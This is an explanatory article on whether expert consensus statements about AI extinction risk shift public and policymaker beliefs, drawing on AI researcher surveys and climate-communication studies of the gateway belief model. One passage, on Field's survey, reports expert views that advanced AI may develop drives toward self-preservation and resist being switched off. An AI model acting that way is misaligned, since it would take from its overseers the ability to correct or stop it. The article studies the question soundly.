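# Do expert consensus statements on AI extinction risk change public and policymaker beliefs?

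## The 2023 extinction statement and how belief change is measured

Expert consensus statements on AI extinction risk are public warnings, signed jointly by AI researchers, company heads and other prominent people, that AI could cause human extinction. The best known is a single sentence signed by several hundred people, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published on 30 May 2023. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that prominent researchers were still issuing such warnings in September 2026. Social scientists have only recently begun to study whether these statements change what the public and policymakers believe, or which measures people favour. Most of their research on this kind of persuasion concerns climate change and vaccines.

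### The sentence and its signers

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signers hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability of extinction, doesn't explain how extinction might happen, and proposes no policy beyond making the risk a priority. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign.

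Roose (2023), in the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers on the first day. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and was then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had Meta's other leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the standard AI textbook's authors, executives from Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities, and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The center's staff verified the signatures by email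 or personal contact.

The Center's website sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group. The second includes Altman, Bill Gates, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate writer Bill McKibben, US Representative Ted Lieu, and the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Martin Hellman. Readers who want to use the list as evidence of what AI experts think would first have to exclude a good part of it.

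### What the organisers wanted

In a preamble to the statement, the Center said it wanted to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher and half of her colleagues may all privately fear a catastrophe, yet keep quiet because each thinks no one else shares the fear. A public list of names removes that reason for silence, even if it changes nobody's view of the risk.

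Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. He said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

Both aims could succeed without changing public opinion. Success would mean that researchers, journalists and politicians now discuss extinction more openly, and that people in the field have a better idea of how many colleagues share the concern. The organisers also had wider hopes. On the day of release they wrote of focusing public and international attention on the issue, and in the press release Hendrycks called on governments to confront it. So it is fair to ask whether the statement persuaded anyone, though the preamble does not promise that it would.

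### A count of names and a share of experts

A consensus statement is a text that many experts sign to show that they share a view. Nearly all the experiments on expert agreement have instead used consensus messages, which state the share of experts who agree on a claim, as in "97% of climate scientists". The AI statement has a number of signers but doesn't give the share of experts who agree.

The list of signers does not show what share of experts agree with the statement, because the Center did not ask a defined group of people whether they agreed and count the answers. The 350 signers would be 35 percent of a field of 1,000 experts but 1 percent of a field of 35,000. Roose reports that the text went first to a few high-profile experts and then to several major AI labs, where some employees signed. Someone who did not sign may disagree with the statement, but may equally have never seen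 it, have disliked the mention of nuclear war, or have an employer who would mind. Surveys of AI researchers are better for estimating the share who agree, because they start from a defined group.

A bare count of signers can mislead, as the Oregon petition on climate change shows. Its signers deny that there is scientific evidence for catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide. In spring 2023 it had 31,487 American signers, 9,029 of them with doctorates. But anyone with a bachelor's degree in a field related to the physical sciences could sign, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation. It also says that the organisers never revealed how many people they had canvassed, and that the signers amount to about 0.3% of American science graduates.

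A large count of names can shift people's idea of what experts think, even when, as with the petition, fewer than 1% of the signers have a background in climate or atmospheric science. When van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, showed the petition's text to 392 people, the group's average estimate of agreement among climate scientists fell from 72% to 63%. Another 338 people saw a pie chart with the 97% message instead, and their average estimate rose from 71% to 90%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a missing denominator, since the petition and the pie chart also support opposite conclusions. It is hard to predict which way the AI statement would shift estimates. A reader could take 350 eminent names for near-unanimity, or take them for a vocal minority and lower their estimate of expert agreement.

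### From a signature to a law

For a statement to change public opinion in a way that politicians would notice, roughly the following has to happen:

1. A person hears of the statement.
2. The person raises their estimate of the share of experts who hold the view. Researchers call this estimate perceived consensus.
3. The person comes to think the risk more real, or more worrying, than before.
4. The person's policy support changes: they now favour some particular measure, such as licences for the largest AI models, more than they did.
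5. The issue climbs in the person's ranking of what matters, so that it counts when they vote or write to a representative. This is salience.

A statement's effect on public belief shrinks at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten people hear of a statement and raise their estimates of expert agreement by an average of 20 points. The average rise across the whole public is then 6 points. If each of those points raises people's own belief in the risk by a fifth of a point, public belief rises by 1.2 points. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it could not detect that change.

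The middle of the list follows the gateway belief model, a theory from climate communication in which a change in perceived consensus leads to changes in a person's other beliefs. *The scientific consensus on climate change as a gateway belief* tested the model on national data from 1,104 people. Raising perceived consensus increased worry about climate change and belief that it is happening and human-caused, and those changes predicted more support for public action. The 2017 experiment fits the model less well. The 97% message raised perceived consensus by about 20 points and support for public action slightly, but van der Linden and colleagues found no notable effect on belief in climate change or worry about it. The order of the steps is therefore a working assumption, and people may skip one.

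Policymakers can respond to a statement before public opinion changes. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the AI statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter the following week. A statement can also influence policy through voters, but this requires every step in the chain, including the last, because a public that mildly favours regulation and never thinks about it puts little pressure on anyone. A statement could thus affect policy without changing public opinion, or the reverse, so evidence about one route is of little use for judging the other.

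### Reading an experiment

To find out whether a message changes beliefs, researchers randomly assign people to see it or not. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a clear difference between them afterwards comes from the message. The group that does not see the message is the control group. In the 2017 experiment, its members solved a neutral word puzzle, and their average estimate of scientific agreement moved by only about a third of a point, so answering the same question twice had almost no effect by itself.

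Random assignment makes the comparison fair among participants, but it does not make them typical of the public. Van der Linden and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of their participants had a college degree, against about a third of American adults, and their average initial estimate of scientific agreement was roughly 72%. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) puts the usual figure for the general public at 57–67%. Experimenters also ensure that everyone in the treatment group sees the message, and they often exclude people who were not paying attention. Cook and colleagues excluded 341 of 1,092 recruits for this reason in one experiment. Outside the laboratory, people may miss a headline about AI or pay little attention to it, so effects there will tend to be smaller.

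Studies report belief change in percentage points or as standardized effect sizes. Percentage points suit questions answered with a percentage. A move from 70.6% to 90.3% is a rise of 19.7 points, or a relative increase of 28%, which makes the same change look larger. But many questions use arbitrary scales, and half a point on a five-point scale of worry can't be compared directly with 20 points of perceived consensus. To compare such results, researchers use a standardized effect size, usually written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average.

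One of Cook and colleagues' comparisons makes a convenient example. Chance put 145 people in a group that read a mock news article giving contrarian scientists the same room as mainstream climate scientists, and 142 in a control group that did not. Average perceived consensus was 68.9% in the control group and 63.5% among those who had read the article. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 22 points in both groups, so

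*d* = (68.9 − 63.5) / 22.15 ≈ 0.24.

By the usual rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.24 means that the average person in the control group gave a higher estimate than about 60% of the people who had read the article, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap is barely statistically significant. If the article had no effect, a gap at least this big would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. Support for climate policy, measured on its own scale, averaged 3.55 in the control group and 3.50 in the group that read the article. Chance could easily account for this difference, which is a *d* of about 0.06.

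Effect sizes from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different standard deviations. Van der Linden and colleagues report a *d* of 1.23 for the 97% message. Their standard errors imply that they divided by the standard deviation of the change between each person's two answers, which was smaller than that of the answers themselves. Dividing the same gain by the 22-point standard deviation in Cook and colleagues' data would give a *d* of about 0.9. The effect is large either way, but comparing the published figures directly would overstate the difference between the two experiments.

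### Why a later poll cannot settle the matter

Comparing polls from before and after the 2023 statement can't separate its effect from the effects of other events in the same months. The Center's press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, so a majority already held something like the signers' view before the statement came out. If a pollster had asked the same question again in July and got 66%, the statement might explain the rise, but so might the other events. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. In May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden, and Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. Millions of people were also trying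 chatbots for the first time. There was no control group of Americans who experienced these events but not the statement.

Comparing people who had heard of the statement with people who had not would be little better, because those who follow AI news probably already held different views. Officials' words and documents present the same problem. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety remarked on how quickly the White House had changed its attitude: a few months earlier the press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, and now a federal research plan called for work on "existential risk". But the statement was only a week old at the time, and governments take longer than that to write research plans, so whatever influenced the drafters had almost certainly reached them earlier.

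## What AI researchers agree and disagree about

The main evidence on what share of AI researchers take extinction risk seriously is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. It ran in October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the results. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people. About 15%, or 2,778 researchers, took part.

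Nearly all the respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

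| Outcome to which respondents gave a probability | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

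A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. Most of them thought extinction improbable, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad. On the first question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

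The numbers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than the broader outcome in the second row, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain the four-point gap between 47% and 51%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a gap that small is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

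The 2023 survey results are also three years old. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents as a group expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. But the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% over the same period. It is therefore unsafe to assume that faster progress since 2023 has made researchers either more or less worried about extinction.

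### Whether the questions inflate the answers

Several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required people to assume that machines better than humans at every task would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts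 had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's existence.

Some of these objections concern who answered the survey, and others concern how the questions influenced their answers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has a good reply to the first kind. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Only about one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. The median therefore can't be explained by a large number of already worried people choosing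 to respond, although the opinions of the 85% who never replied are unknown.

The same finding is weaker evidence against the complaint about wording. Someone who has hardly thought about extinction may enter 5% to mean "I can't rule it out". Grace and her colleagues themselves cite an extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of other rare events. AI Impacts answers that a respondent with a minuscule chance in mind could have entered 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

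Dietterich's point about forced assumptions applies to the first question in the table, which asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The other three did not, and a larger share of respondents answered at least 10% on each of them, so the assumption probably did not create the result.

Surveys with other samples and wordings have mostly found less concern. According to Grace and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from two of the same conferences a similar five-outcome question in 2019, and the median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed. A large number of AI researchers do seem to regard the risk as more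 than negligible, but whether they are a majority depends on the question, and the exact figure of 5% is not very reliable.

Grace also concedes that "risk of extinction" is a loose summary of her results. Her direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, so it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying.

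### A probability and a leading worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. In the summer of 2024, the University College London team invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI-related papers to take a new survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

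Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%) were all more common. Karanam, the study's main coder, drew a strong conclusion in the subtitle of an article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*: "Our survey suggests not".

A person can take a risk seriously without worrying about it most, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity, but is nearly certain that AI-made fakes will distort elections within a few years. In the AI Impacts survey, she is among the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the London survey, she writes "fake news" and is counted under misinformation. When Grace's team showed some of the AI Impacts respondents eleven troubling scenarios,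 the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

The question format also affects each result. Naming extinction makes people consider a risk they might never have raised themselves, while asking for one worry leaves out their second and third. The London categories also split up related fears. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human control, accounted for another 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", but even together with existential risk, these fears were the leading worry of at most 12% of researchers, since one answer could fall into several categories.

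The two surveys also sampled different people. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. They did not pay respondents, whereas AI Impacts paid about $50 each. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. Neither survey can be assumed to represent the whole field.

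### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from common objections to AI safety work.

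The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and were more likely to want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a sufficiently capable system would resist being switched off. Such systems did not exist when Field asked, and experience with current ones can only partly settle the question.

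Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field infers that teaching these concepts would help safety advocates make their case. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also exaggerates the pattern because it included about ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship, who know these concepts from their work.

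### A real risk, a likely one and an urgent one

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently believe that a danger is real enough for specialists to work on and that public talk about it is exaggerated.

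Most respondents in 2023 gave extinction a probability far below one half. People who hear that experts "agree on the risk" may assume that experts think extinction is likely, which the surveys don't support. A small probability can still justify action if the harm is great enough, and some experts judge AI this way. MIT Sloan, the business school, reports that 272 international experts in one study put catastrophic risks from AI "far above standard tolerability thresholds", meaning the levels of danger that societies normally accept.

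The 2023 answers on urgency were mixed. Most respondents (70%) said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues also described the problem that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. A majority (54%) called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

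Researchers were divided over how fast AI should progress. Grace's team asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This result is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, because the earlier question offered no option to stop and asked what would make people optimistic rather than what they favoured. The mix of respondents also matters, because most of Field's safety researchers wanted human-level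 AI "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals were more divided. A consensus message should cite a majority for slowing down only if it also states how many people were questioned, how the pollsters chose them and exactly which options they had.

### What an accurate message could say

The climate message gives the share of scientists who accept that humans are causing global warming. AI extinction risk is a matter of probabilities rather than an accepted fact, so anyone writing a similar message has to choose a threshold, which affects the share they can report. On the first question in the table, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, but only 38% gave at least 10%. A campaigner who wants a majority can get one by lowering the threshold, and readers can judge the result only if the message states the threshold.

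Here are four messages that someone might take from these surveys:

| Message | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, most saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power." | Accurate. It gives the date, the threshold and the broader outcome. |
| "In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority." | Accurate, but misleading as evidence about extinction, because safety research covers every kind of risk from AI. |
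| "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity." | Misleading. It turns the middle of widely scattered answers into a shared estimate, and drops disempowerment. |
| "Only 3% of AI researchers are worried about extinction." | Misleading. About 3% named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. |

The third message is a real Semafor headline, *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. It is misleading because it leaves out both the many researchers who put the chance at 10% or more and the many who put it near zero.

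A message can also be accurate but one-sided. In the same 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. An opponent of regulation could quote that figure with as much justification as a safety group could quote the 58%.

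## How learning of scientific agreement may change other beliefs

An accurate message about AI researchers' views can influence policy through the public only if learning those views changes some of people's own opinions. According to the gateway belief model, people who raise their estimate of expert agreement become slightly more confident in the experts' claim and slightly more worried, which makes them more willing to support action.

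In *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) explain the change in belief by two rules of thumb, that experts are usually right and that a view shared by most of a group is probably correct. They say people find it easier to revise their beliefs about what scientists think than views tied to their own politics, which is why they call perceived consensus a gateway. They expect a weaker effect on worry and policy views, because the message mentions neither.

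### An indirect effect is a product

*The scientific consensus on climate change as a gateway belief* describes the original 2015 experiment. Researchers randomly assigned 1,104 Americans to 11 groups. Ten groups saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and the eleventh saw unrelated material. Everyone answered the same five questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The last question asked whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change.

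To follow the analysis, let *X* be 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for the control group. Let *M* be the change in perceived consensus and *Y* the change in some later belief. *M* is the mediator, the variable that should carry the effect from the message to the belief. Two equations describe the simplest chain:

*M* = *i*₁ + *aX* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c′X* + *bM* + *e*₂

Here *a* is the number of points that the message adds to perceived consensus, and *b* is the number of points of belief that go with each extra point of perceived consensus. Any effect of the message that bypasses perceived consensus is *c′*, the direct effect. The *i* terms are constants, and the *e* terms are individual differences that the equations leave unexplained. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

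*Y* = (*i*₂ + *bi*₁) + (*c′* + *ab*)*X* + (*e*₂ + *be*₁)

The message's total effect on belief is therefore *c′* + *ab*, where *ab* is the indirect effect. In a longer chain, one multiplies the coefficients along each route from the message to the outcome and adds the products.

The coefficients from the 2015 experiment give these results:

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Calculation | Rise in points |
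|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | effect of the message | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.54 × 0.07 + 1.92 × 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Support for action | 1.54 × 0.08 + 1.92 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 | 0.51 |

The change in support is only about 4% as large as the change in perceived consensus. To raise support by one point in this way, a message would have to raise perceived consensus by about 25 points. The longest route, from the message through perceived consensus, belief in human causation and worry to support, adds just 0.05 of a point.

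### Kahan's reanalysis and the reply

Kahan (2017) reanalyzed the experiment's data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* and objected that only the first coefficient, 12.8, compares people who saw the message with people who did not. The published model's only arrow from the message leads to perceived consensus. The other coefficients show correlations between changes in people's answers across the whole sample, including the control group. The 2015 experiment was meant to go beyond earlier research, which offered only correlations of this kind.

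When Kahan compared the groups directly, support for action had risen 2.1 points more among people who saw the message, and belief that climate change is happening 2.5 points more. Chance could explain either difference (*p* = 0.11 and 0.17). Worry rose significantly more in the message group, as did belief that humans are the cause, but seeing the message explained less than 1% of the variation in those changes. Kahan also criticised the question about human causes because it told people to assume that climate change was happening, so their answers could not show whether anyone who denied it outright had changed their mind.

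Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, three of the original authors, replied the same year in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*. They argued that a message can have an indirect effect even when its total effect is not statistically significant, because the total effect combines several routes and is harder to detect far down a causal chain. Their model initially included arrows from the message to every variable, but they dropped those that were not significant once the model accounted for perceived consensus. They estimated the indirect effect on support at 0.50 points, with a standard error of 0.12, which matches the table above apart from rounding. They attributed the uncertainty in the comparisons to the unequal group sizes, with 989 people in the message groups and 115 in the control group.

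The design was too weak to settle the argument. Kahan's figures imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference in support, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from slightly below zero to almost five points. That range includes both zero and the half-point effect that the model implies. Kahan was right that the experiment did not show that the message raised support, but it did not rule out an increase either.

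### The larger experiment

For their replication, published in 2019, van der Linden and colleagues recruited 6,301 Americans and divided them almost equally between a message group and a control group. To disguise the study's purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk-driving rules and the Apple Watch. They told people in the message group that they would see a statement drawn at random from a large database, but all of them read "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". The control group sorted words instead.

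| Measure | Rise in message group | Rise in control group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Every difference between the groups was statistically significant. Worry rose by 0.18 in the control group without any message, nearly two-thirds of the rise in the message group. Before-and-after figures for the message group alone would therefore have greatly overstated the message's effect. Support rose by 0.08 more in the message group than in the control group, on a scale spanning six points.

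Kahan dismissed repeating the study with about six times as many people, arguing that a massive sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. But a larger sample only reduces the uncertainty that had made the first experiment inconclusive, so readers can judge the size of the effect for themselves. Van der Linden and colleagues defended small effects by quoting a 2003 article in which Kahan had argued that modest differences in individual opinion add up to large political ones. In the 2019 paper, they calculated that a *d* of 0.15 roughly equals a move from 50% to 54% in public support. The effect they found on support was smaller than that, and they didn't ask about any particular policy, so the result can't show whether anyone came to favour a carbon tax.

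Some of the large first-step change may also be shallow, because people can repeat a number they have just read without thinking any differently about the climate. In the 2015 data, Kahan found that the most common estimate of scientific agreement rose from 50% to 97% after the message, and nearly a third of the message group gave exactly 97%. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon in which an unrelated high number had no effect on people's estimates. That makes it unlikely that any large number would have raised them, but it doesn't show how many people believed the 97% figure.

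### Why randomizing the message is not enough

The larger experiment shows that the message caused a small rise in support, but not that support rose because perceived consensus rose. Random assignment determined who saw the message, but not how much each person's estimate of scientific agreement then rose. People whose estimates rose by 20 points may also differ from those whose estimates rose by 5 in how far they trust scientists or how carefully they read, among other things.

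Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people who see a message trust climate scientists and half do not. The trusting half raise their estimates of agreement by 20 points and their own belief by 2. The distrustful half raise their estimates by 5, but the message irritates them and their belief falls by 2. Nobody in the control group changes. On average, the message has raised perceived consensus by 12.5 points and left belief unchanged. But within the message group, the trusting half's estimates rose by 15 points more than the distrustful half's, and their change in belief was 4 points higher. So *b* is 4/15, or about 0.27, and the indirect effect is 12.5 × 0.27, or about 3.3 points, which a direct effect of −3.3 cancels. Anyone who reported only the indirect effect would attribute to perceived consensus a gain that came entirely from differences in trust.

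In the 2019 paper, van der Linden and colleagues accept that confirming the later links would take separate experiments that change the beliefs themselves. Their results also complicate the chain, because 0.06 of the total 0.10 link between perceived consensus and support (in standardized units) did not pass through any of the beliefs or the worry they measured. In 2015, the whole effect had appeared to pass through them.

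Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested the link between perceived consensus and belief by pushing perceived consensus both up and down. They told some New Zealand psychology students that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change, and told others that 63% do. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 79% to 92% in the first group and fell from 79% to 67% in the second. Yet average belief in human-caused climate change was nearly the same in the two groups, at 5.47 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale, and the control group's was also 5.44.

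Kerr and Wilson nevertheless calculated a significant indirect effect of 0.16 for the 97% message, which they took as support for the model. Since the total difference from the control group was only 0.03, a direct effect of about −0.13 must have offset most of it. They point out that these students already accepted climate change unusually strongly, so few may have had room to increase their belief. On the safety of genetically modified food, students initially estimated the consensus at 57% on average. A 97% message raised perceived consensus by 30 points, and average belief was 4.37, compared with 4.02 in the control group. A consensus message may therefore change beliefs more on a subject where people know less about what scientists think.

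*The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two online studies with 207 and 755 Americans and found that misinformation about climate change also lowered perceived consensus, which was indirectly linked to lower support for action. This pattern fits the gateway belief model, but misinformation can also weaken belief directly, by giving people reasons to doubt the science.

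### Which belief comes first

People may also infer what scientists think from their own opinions. To look for this, Kerr and Wilson questioned 356 students twice, five months apart, in a second study. They used a cross-lagged analysis, which predicts people's later beliefs and later perceptions of consensus from their earlier answers about both. If perceived consensus shapes belief, people who see more agreement should end up believing more strongly than others who started with the same belief. Kerr and Wilson found no such pattern. Kerr later concluded in *Why do we argue about science?* (2021) that personal beliefs may skew perceptions of scientific agreement.

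Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018), in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs*, objected that the students' average answers had hardly changed between the two surveys. This objection is weak, because individuals can move in opposite directions while the average stays the same. Their stronger objection was that the sample was small, mostly female and already convinced about climate change. For comparison, they analysed a nationally representative American panel, with 1,263 people in March 2015 and 905 in September. Earlier perceived consensus predicted later belief (standardized coefficient 0.24), and earlier belief predicted later perceived consensus (0.16). The difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance.

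If people's beliefs also influence how much consensus they perceive, the gateway model wrongly attributes some of the correlation to perceived consensus, and the product *ab* is too large. Conversation may also matter. *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* reports that Americans who discussed global warming more at the start of a seven-month period later perceived more scientific agreement, and that those who perceived more agreement later discussed the subject more. The coefficients were small, 0.08 and 0.10. The link from perceived agreement to later discussion is relevant to AI because the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted above all to make the subject easier to talk about.

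### Agreement as evidence about the scientists

In the gateway model, learning that scientists agree on a claim strengthens a person's belief in it without changing their opinion of the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) propose that people revise the belief and the opinion together. Near-unanimity might mean that skilled scientists have all found the truth, or that the whole field is biased.

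A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same news can raise both a reader's confidence in a claim and her suspicion that scientists are biased towards it. She initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true, and a 50% chance that the scientists decided in its favour beforehand instead of following the evidence. Scientists who follow the evidence reach near-unanimity 80% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Biased scientists reach it 80% of the time either way. Learning that the scientists are nearly unanimous should raise both her confidence in the claim and her suspicion of bias from 50% to 66%. If she had been certain that the scientists followed the evidence, the same news would have raised her confidence in the claim to 99%.

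Orchinik and colleagues asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and then 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, people rated their own belief and how skilled and biased the scientists on each side were. Among the 847 who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by an average of 0.24 points. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

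Changes in how people saw the scientists, mainly in how skilled they thought the scientists were, accounted for 45% of the effect on belief in this sample. The share was 40% in a second sample and only 9% in a third, so its size is very uncertain. These shares are also indirect effects, and they have the same weakness that Kahan found in the gateway model, because nobody randomized people's impressions of the scientists' skill.

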